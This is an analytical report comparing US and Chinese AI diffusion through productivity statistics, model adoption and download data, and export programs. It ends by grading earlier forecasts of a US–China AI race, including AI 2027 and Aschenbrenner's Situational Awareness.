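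Those numbers count sales, so a Unitree robot bought by a laboratory in Texas to study walking adds to the Chinese share. Even if all 19,100 had been installed in Chinese factories, they would equal less than three weeks of the country's conventional robot installations. UBTECH's humanoids still had trouble with precise hand movements, as Hao Chen said, so many of the robots in factories are probably there for testing. For now, humanoids show that China can manufacture a new product quickly and cheaply. That ability would matter a great deal for diffusion if the robots became good enough to do ordinary jobs.

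The industry also depends on frontier technology. MERICS's *Embodied AI* finds that Chinese makers of humanoid robots rely on Nvidia's AI chips and software, although they are quickly finding domestic suppliers for other hardware.

### Two measures of productivity

If AI is useful in these factories, it should eventually show up in productivity. *Labor productivity* is output per hour of work. It goes up when people work with better methods, but also when they simply have more machines. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is what remains after economists subtract the contribution of the extra machines. In growth rates, the usual formula is

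TFP growth = growth in output per hour − α × growth in capital per hour,

where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third.

Suppose a factory buys robots that increase its capital per hour worked by 24 percent, and its labor productivity, or output per hour worked, rises by 10 percent. Under the formula, 8 points of that growth (a third of 24) come from the additional capital, so TFP has grown by only 2 percent. A country that fills its factories with expensive machines can therefore have fast growth in labor productivity and almost none in TFP.

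This distinction matters for both countries. China has grown for decades by investing heavily. In the United States, companies are spending enormous sums on data centers. That spending can raise output per hour before the firms that rent the computing power learn to do anything new with it.

### Why productivity can fall first

A new technology can lower measured productivity for years before raising it. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the *productivity J-curve*.

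An insurance office might have 100 employees who each process one claim an hour. Its manager takes ten of them off claims to clean up old records and redesign the work around AI. The office now processes 90 claims an hour with the same 100 people, so its productivity has fallen by 10 percent. The ten employees' work is valuable, but statisticians count little of it as investment because nobody sells it. Two years later, the ten return to claims, and the redesigned office processes 120 an hour. The statistics then exaggerate the improvement because they leave out most of the preparation.

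McElheran and her colleagues found a J-curve in American factories. Plants that adopted industrial AI became less productive and less profitable at first. The losses were worst at older firms, where about a third of the loss came from abandoning established ways of managing production. Among plants that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 grew more strongly later, a delay similar to the one with electric motors. The later data would leave out any plants that AI helped to ruin.

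The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because a country that is reorganizing its firms around AI could have the same figures as one that is wasting its money. Anyone who explains low growth as the bottom of a J-curve should be able to show that firms are retraining people and changing how they work. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) also predicts that the gains will take time, and describes AI's net effect on the economy as uncertain.

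### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures output per hour for American businesses outside farming. In the third quarter of 2026, this measure rose by about 0.9 percent, which BLS reported as an annual rate of 3.6 percent. Quarterly figures vary a lot, with annual rates from −0.9 to 5.2 percent in 2025 alone, so longer periods are more informative.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
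|---|---|
| Previous business cycle, late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| 2025, compared with 2024 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

BLS (2026) gives the averages for the two business cycles, FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) gives the rate for 2025, and BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the latest rate.

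American productivity has clearly grown faster since 2019 than it did before. But that period starts three years before ChatGPT's release, and growth in 2025 and 2026, when tens of millions of people used AI, was no faster than the average since 2019. AI might have offset what would otherwise have been a slowdown, but the simpler explanation is that something else caused most of the improvement.

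In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, mostly completed in June 2026, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge AI's effect on overall productivity to be small so far. They attribute the recent pickup to factors that predate generative AI. They found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, so a large effect would have been surprising.

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Daron Acemoglu, 2024) estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years. It multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably take over in that time (just under 5 percent) by the average cost saving on those tasks (about 14 percent). Both inputs may be too low, because models have improved a great deal since the paper was published.

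Bick, Blandin and Deming, whose survey found that Americans used AI in 5.7 percent of their working hours, also asked workers how much time it saved them. They estimated from the answers that generative AI had raised labor productivity by up to 1.3 percent between ChatGPT's release and August 2025. That is almost half a percentage point a year, about seven times Acemoglu's annual figure. The estimate is probably too high, because people misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI, and a worker who finishes a report an hour early may not produce anything else in that hour.

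Output per worker in the information sector, which includes software publishing, telecommunications and data centers, grew by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Growth had averaged 7.7 percent since 2010. The sector employs 1.8 percent of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so it accounts for roughly 7 percent of output. If AI caused all six percentage points of the extra growth, it added about 0.4 percentage points to the growth of the whole economy.

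Some of that growth isn't diffusion in Ding's sense, though. Carollo and colleagues note that companies that produce AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. When such a company doubles its sales without doubling its staff, the information sector becomes more productive even if the company's customers don't. Leading-sector theory would predict rapid growth in a new industry like this, but Ding's theory requires that growth to spread to banks, hospitals and factories. American manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

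Company executives are more optimistic. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that they increasingly mention AI when they tell investors about productivity improvements. They may have noticed gains that national statistics are too coarse to detect, but they also know investors like to hear about AI.

### Productivity in China

China's National Bureau of Statistics reported that output per worker grew by 4.9 percent in 2024, more than twice the American rate. It also reported economic growth of 5 percent in 2025. Since the workforce isn't growing, output per worker must have risen about as fast by the official count.

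Most of this has familiar causes. China is still poorer than the United States and can grow by adopting methods that richer countries already use. When a farmhand takes a factory job, national output per worker usually rises even if the farm and the factory work as before. The American measure leaves out farms and counts hours instead of workers, so the two countries' rates aren't strictly comparable.

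World Bank economists estimated that China's total factor productivity (TFP) growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7 percent between 2009 and 2018. In those later years, China was installing robots faster than any other country. Many other things were going wrong, including wasteful construction, so the slowdown doesn't mean the robots were useless. But it does show that a country can automate on a huge scale while its overall efficiency hardly improves.

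The official growth figures may also be too high. Local officials have long had reason to exaggerate, since their careers depend partly on meeting targets. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated that China's economy grew 2.4 to 2.8 percent in 2024, about half the official rate. Other economists think the official figure is closer to the truth. If Rhodium is right, output per worker was growing only slightly faster in China than in the United States.

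Studies of individual firms avoid some of these problems. In a 2024 article in the Chinese journal *Management World*, Yao Jiaquan and colleagues measured AI use by counting AI-related words in listed companies' annual reports and patents. Companies that used more of these words were more productive, partly because they employed more skilled workers.

The study provides some evidence that AI helps Chinese firms, but how much a company writes about AI is a poor measure of how much it uses the technology. A company may write about AI because the government is subsidizing it. Successful companies can also more easily afford new technology, so productivity may lead to AI use as well as result from it. The study also leaves out small firms because it covers only listed companies, which are among the largest in China.

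### Whether AI explains any difference between the countries

No one can yet attribute any difference in productivity growth between the United States and China to AI, and most of the growth in both countries has other explanations. China's output per worker was growing faster than America's long before either country had chatbots, and the improvement in American productivity growth since the 2010s began before ChatGPT was released.

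The effects economists are looking for are also small compared with the errors in the data. Suppose AI adds 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in one country and 0.2 in the other. That difference would add up over decades, but in a single year it is about a tenth of the gap between Rhodium's and the Chinese government's estimates of China's growth in 2024. BLS also later revised its March 2026 estimate for the United States in the last quarter of 2025 by 0.2 points.

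Comparing industries within each country is more likely to detect an effect. If AI is raising productivity, industries that use it heavily should show faster productivity growth than similar industries that don't, and the difference should appear after they adopt it. The American information sector may be an early example. A stronger example would be gains at both small and large firms in an industry that buys its AI from others, such as insurance or furniture making.

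## Use of Chinese and American models in other countries

If a Kenyan insurer becomes more efficient by using a Chinese model, Kenya's productivity rises but China's doesn't. A country's share of the world AI market, which Brad Smith and others in Washington also call diffusion, is therefore different from diffusion in Ding's sense.

In Ding's theory, adopting a technology makes a country more productive, and higher productivity makes that same country more powerful. Suppose the Kenyan insurer saves $500,000 a year on claims and pays Alibaba $20,000 for access to its Qwen model. Kenya keeps $480,000 of the gain, and China gets $20,000 minus Alibaba's cost of running the model.

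The economic case for winning foreign users is closer to leading-sector theory than to Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory, because it relies on export profits. Japan's experience with electronics is evidence against leading-sector theory. Someone persuaded by Ding's book would need a separate reason to care about world market share.

### Chatbot visits and model downloads

In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a RAND study from January 2026, Wang and Siler-Evans used data from Similarweb, a company that tracks web traffic, to estimate visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services. Monthly visits rose from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to almost 8.2 billion in August 2025, when about 93 percent went to American services. These totals include visits from within the United States and China, so they don't measure only foreign use.

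Chinese models' share of use jumped from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released R1, then fell to about 6 percent by August. Over the first eight months of 2025, their share exceeded 20 percent in 11 countries and 10 percent in 30. The largest gains were in Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America.

Wang and Siler-Evans considered whether prices, languages or diplomacy explained the rise in China's share, and found none of these explanations convincing. Chinese companies charged developers a sixth to a quarter of American prices, but most people use chatbots for free. The most likely explanation is quality, because China's share rose in all 135 countries once it had a competitive model. If so, foreign use depends heavily on frontier capability, at least for chatbots that anyone can open in a browser.

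The study leaves out phone apps, models that people run on their own computers, and the paid APIs that businesses use to build AI into their software. APIs brought in about 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue. The study probably understates China's share, since many Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones aren't. Its data also end in August 2025, before China's labs released their strongest models.

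The pattern is almost reversed for open-weight models, which developers share on Hugging Face, a website that counts downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main text models, sorted by the developer's home country, and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025.

| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
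| Visits to AI websites (Wang and Siler-Evans) | August 2025 | About 93% | About 6% |
| Total downloads of the main open text models (Lambert and Brand) | March 2026 | 723 million | 1.15 billion |
| Hugging Face downloads of the best-known model families | 2026, to mid-August | Google 418 million, Meta 227 million | Qwen 2.05 billion |

The last row corrects the common mistake of comparing download counts that cover different platforms and periods. Alibaba announced in August that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads, and *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compared this total with the figures for Google and Meta. Alibaba's total is cumulative and covers all platforms, while the Google and Meta figures cover only Hugging Face in 2026, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade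 promotion body. Measured on the same basis, Qwen still had almost five times as many downloads as Google.

China's share of model downloads depends on which downloads are counted. It is 56 percent in Lambert and Brand's data and 41 percent over the past year according to Hugging Face (2026). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) puts it at 17.1 percent after removing duplicate downloads. About half of all downloads on Hugging Face are of models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country, and a count limited to well-known labs excludes them.

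Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so one programmer's automated tests might download a small model a hundred times a day, while a bank might download a large model once and use it to serve a million customers. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

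OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, provides better evidence. Among its ten most-used open models, Chinese ones processed 72.7 percent of tokens in January 2026, up from 2.8 percent 14 months earlier. That figure excludes closed models such as Claude, so it doesn't contradict the web traffic data, which show that chatbot users mostly visited American sites.

Developers also adapt open models and publish the results, which analysts call derivatives. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) reported that Qwen had over 100,000 derivatives by the end of 2025, more than any Western model family. Alibaba's own figure in August 2026 was over 300,000. Some derivatives are only compressed copies or experiments that nobody else uses. But Lambert and Brand excluded repackaged copies and models with five or fewer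 downloads, and still found that 70 percent of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Chinese models.

### What a developer gets from a model it gives away

Wang and Siler-Evans give four reasons to want foreign users. These users bring revenue to cover the cost of building models, influence over matters such as technical standards, and data for training the next model. A country's own citizens and allies are also safer from surveillance if they don't rely on a rival's AI. Dependence is another possible benefit, since a government whose ministries run on foreign AI may hesitate to offend the supplier.

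Most of these benefits depend on the developer running the model and customers connecting to it. Anyone can run an open-weight model without paying or contacting its developer, so the benefits are less certain for these models, which are the kind China is best at spreading.

Alibaba earns no revenue when someone downloads Qwen, but it can charge companies that would rather not run the model themselves. Rai reports that Alibaba sells Qwen through its cloud service in Southeast Asia and Africa. Other cloud companies can also offer Qwen, though, and a Brazilian retailer that runs it on Amazon's servers, for example, pays Amazon. CSIS notes that Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the world's cloud infrastructure market.

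Foreign users of closed models don't always pay either. About 98 percent of ChatGPT's users were on the free version when Wang and Siler-Evans did their research. But OpenAI can limit free use or start charging for it, while Alibaba can't charge for a copy of a model that someone already has.

A company that runs its own chatbot can learn from users' questions if its terms allow it, but a company that releases a model for download may not receive any data from its users. Luong argues that Chinese labs benefit instead from building on one another's published work. ByteDance, for example, adapted a Qwen model to write video captions, and the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. This is an advantage, but American labs can study the same published models.

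In Luong's other feedback loop, AI used in factories generates production data that can improve later models. In one Guangdong factory, cameras and AI reduced equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved over a million yuan a year. This benefit comes from diffusion within China and would exist even if no foreigner used Qwen. The data also may not reach the labs. Tang Jie, a cofounder of Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data were still "fragmented and scattered".

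Open-weight models create little dependence on the country that produces them, because nobody can withdraw a model that a foreign government has already downloaded. By contrast, a brief ban in the summer of 2026 cut off overseas access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Open-weight Chinese models therefore appeal to governments that fear losing access, but they also give Beijing little leverage over those governments. Beijing could tell its labs to stop publishing new models, but foreign users would then fall behind gradually and have time to switch.

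**Influence over standards** seems the most likely benefit of open weights, because many developers can build on the same model. Luong warns that the United States could lose the ability to set technical standards and norms. Downloaded Chinese models may also keep avoiding topics that Chinese regulations restrict. Both governments take this influence seriously. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) find that both countries' AI action plans call for open models, a change of direction for the United States.

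Meta's experience suggests that such influence may not last. Its Llama models were the basis of 44 percent of new derivatives in August 2024 but only 11 percent by February 2026. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of open-model use peaked at 37.4 percent in January 2025, and a year later none of its models was in the top ten. Llama's popularity did not lock developers in, and Qwen could lose developers just as quickly, although a company that has built many products around one model will find it harder to switch than a person changing chatbots.

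### American firms that run Chinese models

According to Luong, Airbnb uses the Chinese model Qwen for customer service because it is cheap and about as capable as leading American models. This counts toward the United States in a measure of where AI is used, but toward China in a measure of whose models are used.

| Measure | Country it credits |
|---|---|
| Share of firms that use AI | United States |
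| Output per hour | United States, if the chatbot saves its staff work |
| Downloads and derivatives, by original developer | China |
| Revenue from running the model | The home country of whichever company runs it |
| Visits to AI websites | Neither, because customers stay on Airbnb's site |

Under Ding's theory, the United States would get credit when Airbnb's engineers use foreign technology. Cheap Chinese models could even help the United States stay ahead in domestic diffusion if American firms use them better than Chinese firms do.

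Airbnb saves money by not using OpenAI's models, but this leaves OpenAI with less to spend on research. If many firms did the same, AI would diffuse further through the American economy at the expense of American frontier capability. Whether someone favors that trade-off would depend on which they think matters more.

Nobody has a good count of how many firms do this. Luong repeats an estimate that 80 percent of American startups build on Chinese models, but that figure is a rough guess by one partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It also covers only startups, which are more likely than most American businesses to have engineers who can adapt a model.

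Chinese models carry some risks as well. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to cyberattack than comparable American ones. A firm that runs a model on its own servers avoids sending data to China, but it still has to deal with the model's weaknesses. It can also choose an American open model instead. OpenAI's largest open model and one of Nvidia's drew 17 to 20 times the downloads that Lambert and Brand set as a target for models of similar size.

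### Government offers to other countries

The American AI Exports Program is the US government's main effort to win foreign customers for American AI. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invited groups of companies to offer "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data, models, security and applications. The agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) confirmed that the program had 78 applications by July 2026. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that this was three times what officials had expected, and that some of them worried they had too few staff for the government's growing commercial diplomacy.

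According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), the Commerce Department approved the first 33 groups on November 16, including one led by Salesforce. (The department now says "SI", for super intelligence, instead of AI.) American diplomats will show foreign buyers a menu of the approved packages, which may get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. From November 30, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack.

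These results are counts of sellers, not buyers. Even a signed contract would be weak evidence of success if the customer was going to buy American technology anyway. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned in June against using the program to approve deals that companies would pursue without it.

In the largest export announcement that month, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed on November 23 to allow up to 300,000 advanced chips to go to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention the export program. Two-thirds of the chips are for data centers that American companies will operate there, and the rest are for Qatar's national AI company. The deal would bring revenue to American chipmakers, but it may not spread American models, because the security terms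 that Commerce lists restrict who can use the chips but don't specify which models must run on them.

Washington has also made some exports harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, requires licenses to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that chips will reach unauthorized users. Companies with an American parent are exempt if they report their activities. A Malaysian company that wants its own AI data center therefore needs a license that an American competitor in Malaysia can avoid, and the licensing delay might make Chinese suppliers more appealing.

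China offers developing countries free models and cheap cloud services, along with extensive diplomacy. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that China is also pursuing a full AI stack of its own, starting with chips. Its domestic shortage of advanced chips probably limits how many it can export.

Wang and Siler-Evans counted 401 AI cooperation announcements by Chinese embassies and 304 by American ones between 2015 and May 2025. By 2024, China's cooperation had reached 113 countries and America's 91. China also worked more often through groups of countries, such as BRICS and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The count gives a guest lecture the same weight as a major research agreement and doesn't measure the results of either.

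Diplomacy may help Chinese companies win government contracts, but it seems to have done little to increase use of their chatbots abroad. Chinese embassies had been promoting AI cooperation since about 2018, yet hardly anyone outside China and Hong Kong used Chinese chatbots until DeepSeek released R1.

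## What forecasts of a US–China AI race predicted

A bad forecast of a US–China AI race isn't enough to support the claim, made by Ding's supporters, that forecasters tracked the wrong variable. An analyst who predicted in 2023 that America's best models would stay three years ahead misjudged the frontier gap, but the gap may still have been the right variable to track.

A variable is wrong for a forecast if it fails to predict the outcome, or if another variable predicts it better. Whether forecasts of the race used the wrong variable therefore depends on which outcome they were meant to predict. They have tried to predict the size of the gap in frontier capability, how the two governments will behave, and which country will gain power.

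Predicting the frontier gap requires tracking frontier capability, and adoption surveys would help little. Government behavior depends mostly on what officials believe, which may have little to do with either frontier capability or diffusion capacity. Ding's criticism is about predicting power, for which the two measures are competing predictors.

Comparing two countries is a poor test of which measure better predicts the winner. If one measure favors the United States and the other favors China, one of them will match the outcome, but a coin toss would also have an even chance of being right. Economists could test adoption more thoroughly by checking whether the countries that used AI most in 2025 grow fastest in the following decades. They can't do this for frontier capability, because hardly any other country builds models near the frontier.

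### The size of the gap

The most accurate forecast of the gap is in *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, with Eli Lifland and colleagues. In it, the fictional Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind its fictional American rival, OpenBrain, in mid-2026. CAISI estimated the real gap at eight months that spring and six months that summer. *AI 2027* attributes the gap to China's shortage of advanced chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, supports that explanation and still treats scarce computing power as a central problem.

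Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding made a less accurate forecast in their 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess". Ding drew on the essay when he told the Senate that China trailed by "years, not months" in language models. The three had studied 26 Chinese models and thought censorship, a lack of good Chinese-language text and dependence on American chips were holding the labs back.

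Epoch AI's estimates for 2023 to 2025 never put the gap above 14 months, so "years" was probably too strong even at the time. Ding later said on The New Bazaar that the shortage of text had eased because Chinese labs also trained on English. Underrating China's labs was a mistake, but it doesn't count against his theory of diffusion, which doesn't cover how fast labs catch up.

Ding also told the senators that America's lead in AI capabilities "should endure". It has lasted three years so far, though it has shrunk. This only weakly supports the diffusion school, because people who tracked the frontier also expected an American lead.

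In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that in a few years American labs' secret methods might be worth as much as having 10 or even 100 times more computing power. But he also wrote that China could erase this advantage by stealing the methods. His overall forecast is therefore hard to score, because it is consistent with either a large gap or a small one.

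*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades a narrower claim of his, that open models would fade and leave the United States with a durable advantage. It rates this "wrong" because the best open Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. One reader objected that this gap still gave the leaders a real advantage. The author agreed that the two claims were different and promised to reopen the verdict if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models. "Wrong" seems fair for the claim that open models would fade.

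### A government AGI project in Washington

Aschenbrenner made his boldest dated prediction in another chapter, *The Project*, where he wrote that the United States would get "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

He based this on how he expected officials to react. Models would keep improving until most scientists and officials agreed that AGI was close. Frightening demonstrations, such as AI that could hack critical systems, would then convince Washington that startups couldn't protect the technology from spies and shouldn't control it. He compared this to early 2020, when politicians dismissed Covid and then, within weeks, shut down the country and spent trillions. He predicted that the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would again spend trillions, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

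In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). This was a recommendation, so it can't be right or wrong in the way a forecast can, though people often cite it as one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) presents the proposal and Aschenbrenner's essay as parts of one growing campaign for government involvement.

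By late 2026 Washington was much more involved in AI, but it had no such project.

- **November 2025:** Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. Agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects by July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. That is half a percent of the first of Aschenbrenner's trillions, and it pays for using AI in science, not for building AGI.
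- **June 2026:** Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement that would give the government early access to the strongest models. The order rules out mandatory licensing, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- **September 2026:** Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.
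- **October 2026:** He created a four-member "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026).

The government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and that the rewards will go to whoever builds the largest "ecosystem". Its initiatives include AI lessons in schools and exports of American technology. These are much closer to diffusion than to a secret laboratory, although the new name could suggest that the AGI project has started.

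Aschenbrenner was right that a frightening capability would change the mood. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's Mythos and similar models had led an administration committed to deregulation to prepare to act as a gatekeeper. But according to R&D World, Trump had planned to sign an order with a 90-day review period on May 21 and canceled the signing hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks told him that the order would slow American labs in their competition with China. *AI 2027* has a similar scene, set in February 2027, in which advisers from the technology industry persuade the president not to nationalize OpenBrain.

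Aschenbrenner's prediction is still unresolved because its deadline runs to 2028. It is also broad. He wrote that the project might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, in which case a few large contracts might count as fulfilling it. A stricter test would be whether the government directs the leading labs' research.

### China's expected turn to AGI

Aschenbrenner expected "extraordinary efforts" from the Chinese Communist Party once it "wakes up to AGI", but gave no date. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, China's leader, who has long preferred manufacturing to software, changes his mind in mid-2026 and starts to nationalize AI research. Companies begin sharing their methods, and over the next year their best researchers merge into a single group led by DeepCent. China builds a huge new data center beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The group already uses almost half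 of China's AI computing power and receives over 80 percent of new chips.

There is no public sign that China has formed a national AI group with half the country's computing power. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in spring 2026, found that Beijing had made no concerted move to centralize computing power. It appeared slightly too early to settle the matter, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept releasing competing models in the second half of the year. In November, Moonshot was also worried about losing access to chips overseas, which would be odd if it belonged to such a group.

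Webster mentions the possibility that China has a secret program, along with speculation about a vast military complex near Beijing. The data center described in the scenario would be one of the largest in the world, which would make it harder to miss than a small secret laboratory.

Another possible defense of the scenario is that events are running late. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's first year with reality and found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario placed China's turn about 15 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, it would come after about 23 months, around March 2027.

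This defense is only partly convincing. The 65 percent comes from measures such as test scores, company valuations and computing power, and political decisions may not follow the same schedule. The authors also called their forecast through the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest. That was reasonable for chips and test scores, because they follow trends, but not for a decision by China's leader.

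### Forecasts based on putting AI to use

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, also forecast a race in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, but he expected it to be about applying AI rather than advancing the frontier. He argued that the most important research had already happened and that the age of discovery in AI was giving way to an age of implementation. He thought countries now needed plenty of data, determined entrepreneurs, many competent engineers and a helpful government, and that China had the advantage in most of these.

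Lee emphasized ordinary engineers much as Ding did later, yet he favored China, while Ding favored the United States.

Lee put the balance in autonomous AI, which includes driverless cars, at 90–10 in America's favor in 2018 and expected it to be even within five years. Waymo and Baidu reached the same number of driverless rides a week in 2025, so by that measure his forecast was off by at most two years. The evidence on adoption is too mixed to settle his broader claim that implementation would favor China.

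His premise has held up less well. Four years after the book appeared, ChatGPT began a new period of discovery, led by American labs. A forecaster who watched only implementation would have missed one of the most important events in AI of the past decade. Ding told The New Bazaar that governments face a similar risk. A government that had designed its training programs around image recognition a few years earlier might have been unprepared for language models.

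In the same December 2024 interview, Ding said that the United States was "very well positioned to win" in the long run. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) similarly predicts that the countries that put inventions into widespread use will benefit most. Neither forecast has a deadline.

### Which lead would decide a war

Aschenbrenner's forecast about power most directly challenges these views. He used the 1991 Gulf War as his model. A coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed much of Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war and lost only 292 people. He thought superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of progress, about the same as the coalition's lead.

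By the same arithmetic, a six-month lead would be worth only five years of ordinary progress, which would be useful but not overwhelming. Aschenbrenner has to assume faster progress to argue that months could be decisive, such as a jump within those months from human-level AI to far superhuman AI able to disable an enemy's forces by hacking.

The coalition's victory in the Gulf War also depended partly on diffusion. Its forces already had guided weapons and better tank sights, which would not have won the battle as laboratory designs. Aschenbrenner's answer is that robot factories will produce new weapons very quickly, which would make a slow military bureaucracy matter much less. This forecast cannot be tested yet because it concerns what happens after superintelligence.

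### The scores

| Forecast | Claim | What the forecaster tracked | By late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, 2018 | An age of implementation favors China | Data, engineers, entrepreneurs, state support | Evidence on adoption conflicts | Undecided |
| Lee, 2018 | The countries draw level in autonomous AI by 2023 | The same | Similar numbers of driverless rides in 2025 | Right, perhaps late |
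| Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023 | China trails by years in language models | Frontier gap | Four to eight months in the first half of 2026 | Wrong |
| Ding, 2023 | America's lead in AI should endure | Mainly diffusion capacity | Smaller lead at the frontier | Right so far |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Open models fade, and the US keeps a durable advantage | Frontier capability | Open models only months behind | Wrong |
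| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | AI progress and officials' alarm | More government involvement, no project | Undecided |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A short lead in superintelligence decides military power | Frontier capability | Not yet testable | Undecided |
| Review commission, 2024 | Congress should fund a Manhattan Project-style program | – | No such program | Not a forecast |
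| *AI 2027*, 2025 | China's best lab is six months behind in mid-2026 | Computing power and research speed | Six to eight months | Right |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | China starts to merge its AI research in mid-2026 | Frontier competition | Rival labs, no public sign of a merger | Wrong on public evidence |

The factual part of the fifth premise, that race forecasters based their predictions on leads in frontier capability, is true of Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* but not of Lee. Some official warnings also relied on such leads. Ding told the senators that the National Security Commission on AI had supported its warning about China with counts of breakthrough papers and startup investment.

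The other half of the claim, that forecasters who focused on frontier capability tracked the wrong variable, has much less support. Their clearest mistake was about China's government, and a better measure of China's diffusion capacity wouldn't have corrected it. China's published plans, which had emphasized uses of AI since 2017, would have helped more. Kokotajlo and colleagues knew about the government's preference for manufacturing but bet that fear of losing the race would override it.

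No forecast about power has come due, so nobody can yet say which variable predicts it better.

### Whether use before AGI can count against a forecast about AGI

Someone who expects a race to AGI can object that adoption figures are irrelevant because AGI will give its first owner an enormous advantage, however many insurance offices use chatbots in 2026. Similarly, counting the hospitals that used radium in 1940 would have been a poor way to predict who would gain from the atomic bomb.

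The diffusion school should accept that high adoption in one country can't refute a claim about a technology that doesn't exist yet. A lead in today's models can't confirm the claim either, for the same reason. American firms could stay six months ahead until 2030, and that wouldn't show that a six-month lead would be decisive after AGI.

The objection also applies to only some of the forecasts. The forecasters expected open models, Chinese centralization and an American government project to appear before superintelligence or on the way to it, and gave dates for some of them, so these predictions can already be tested.

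A harder problem is that people who expect AGI soon can keep postponing its predicted arrival. *AI 2027* describes AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. After grading their first year of predictions, the forecasters calculated that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if they allowed for slower growth in computing power. They showed their method and explained the change, as forecasters should. But a government that spends nothing on adoption because AGI is always forecast to be two or three years away could lose a decade of growth.

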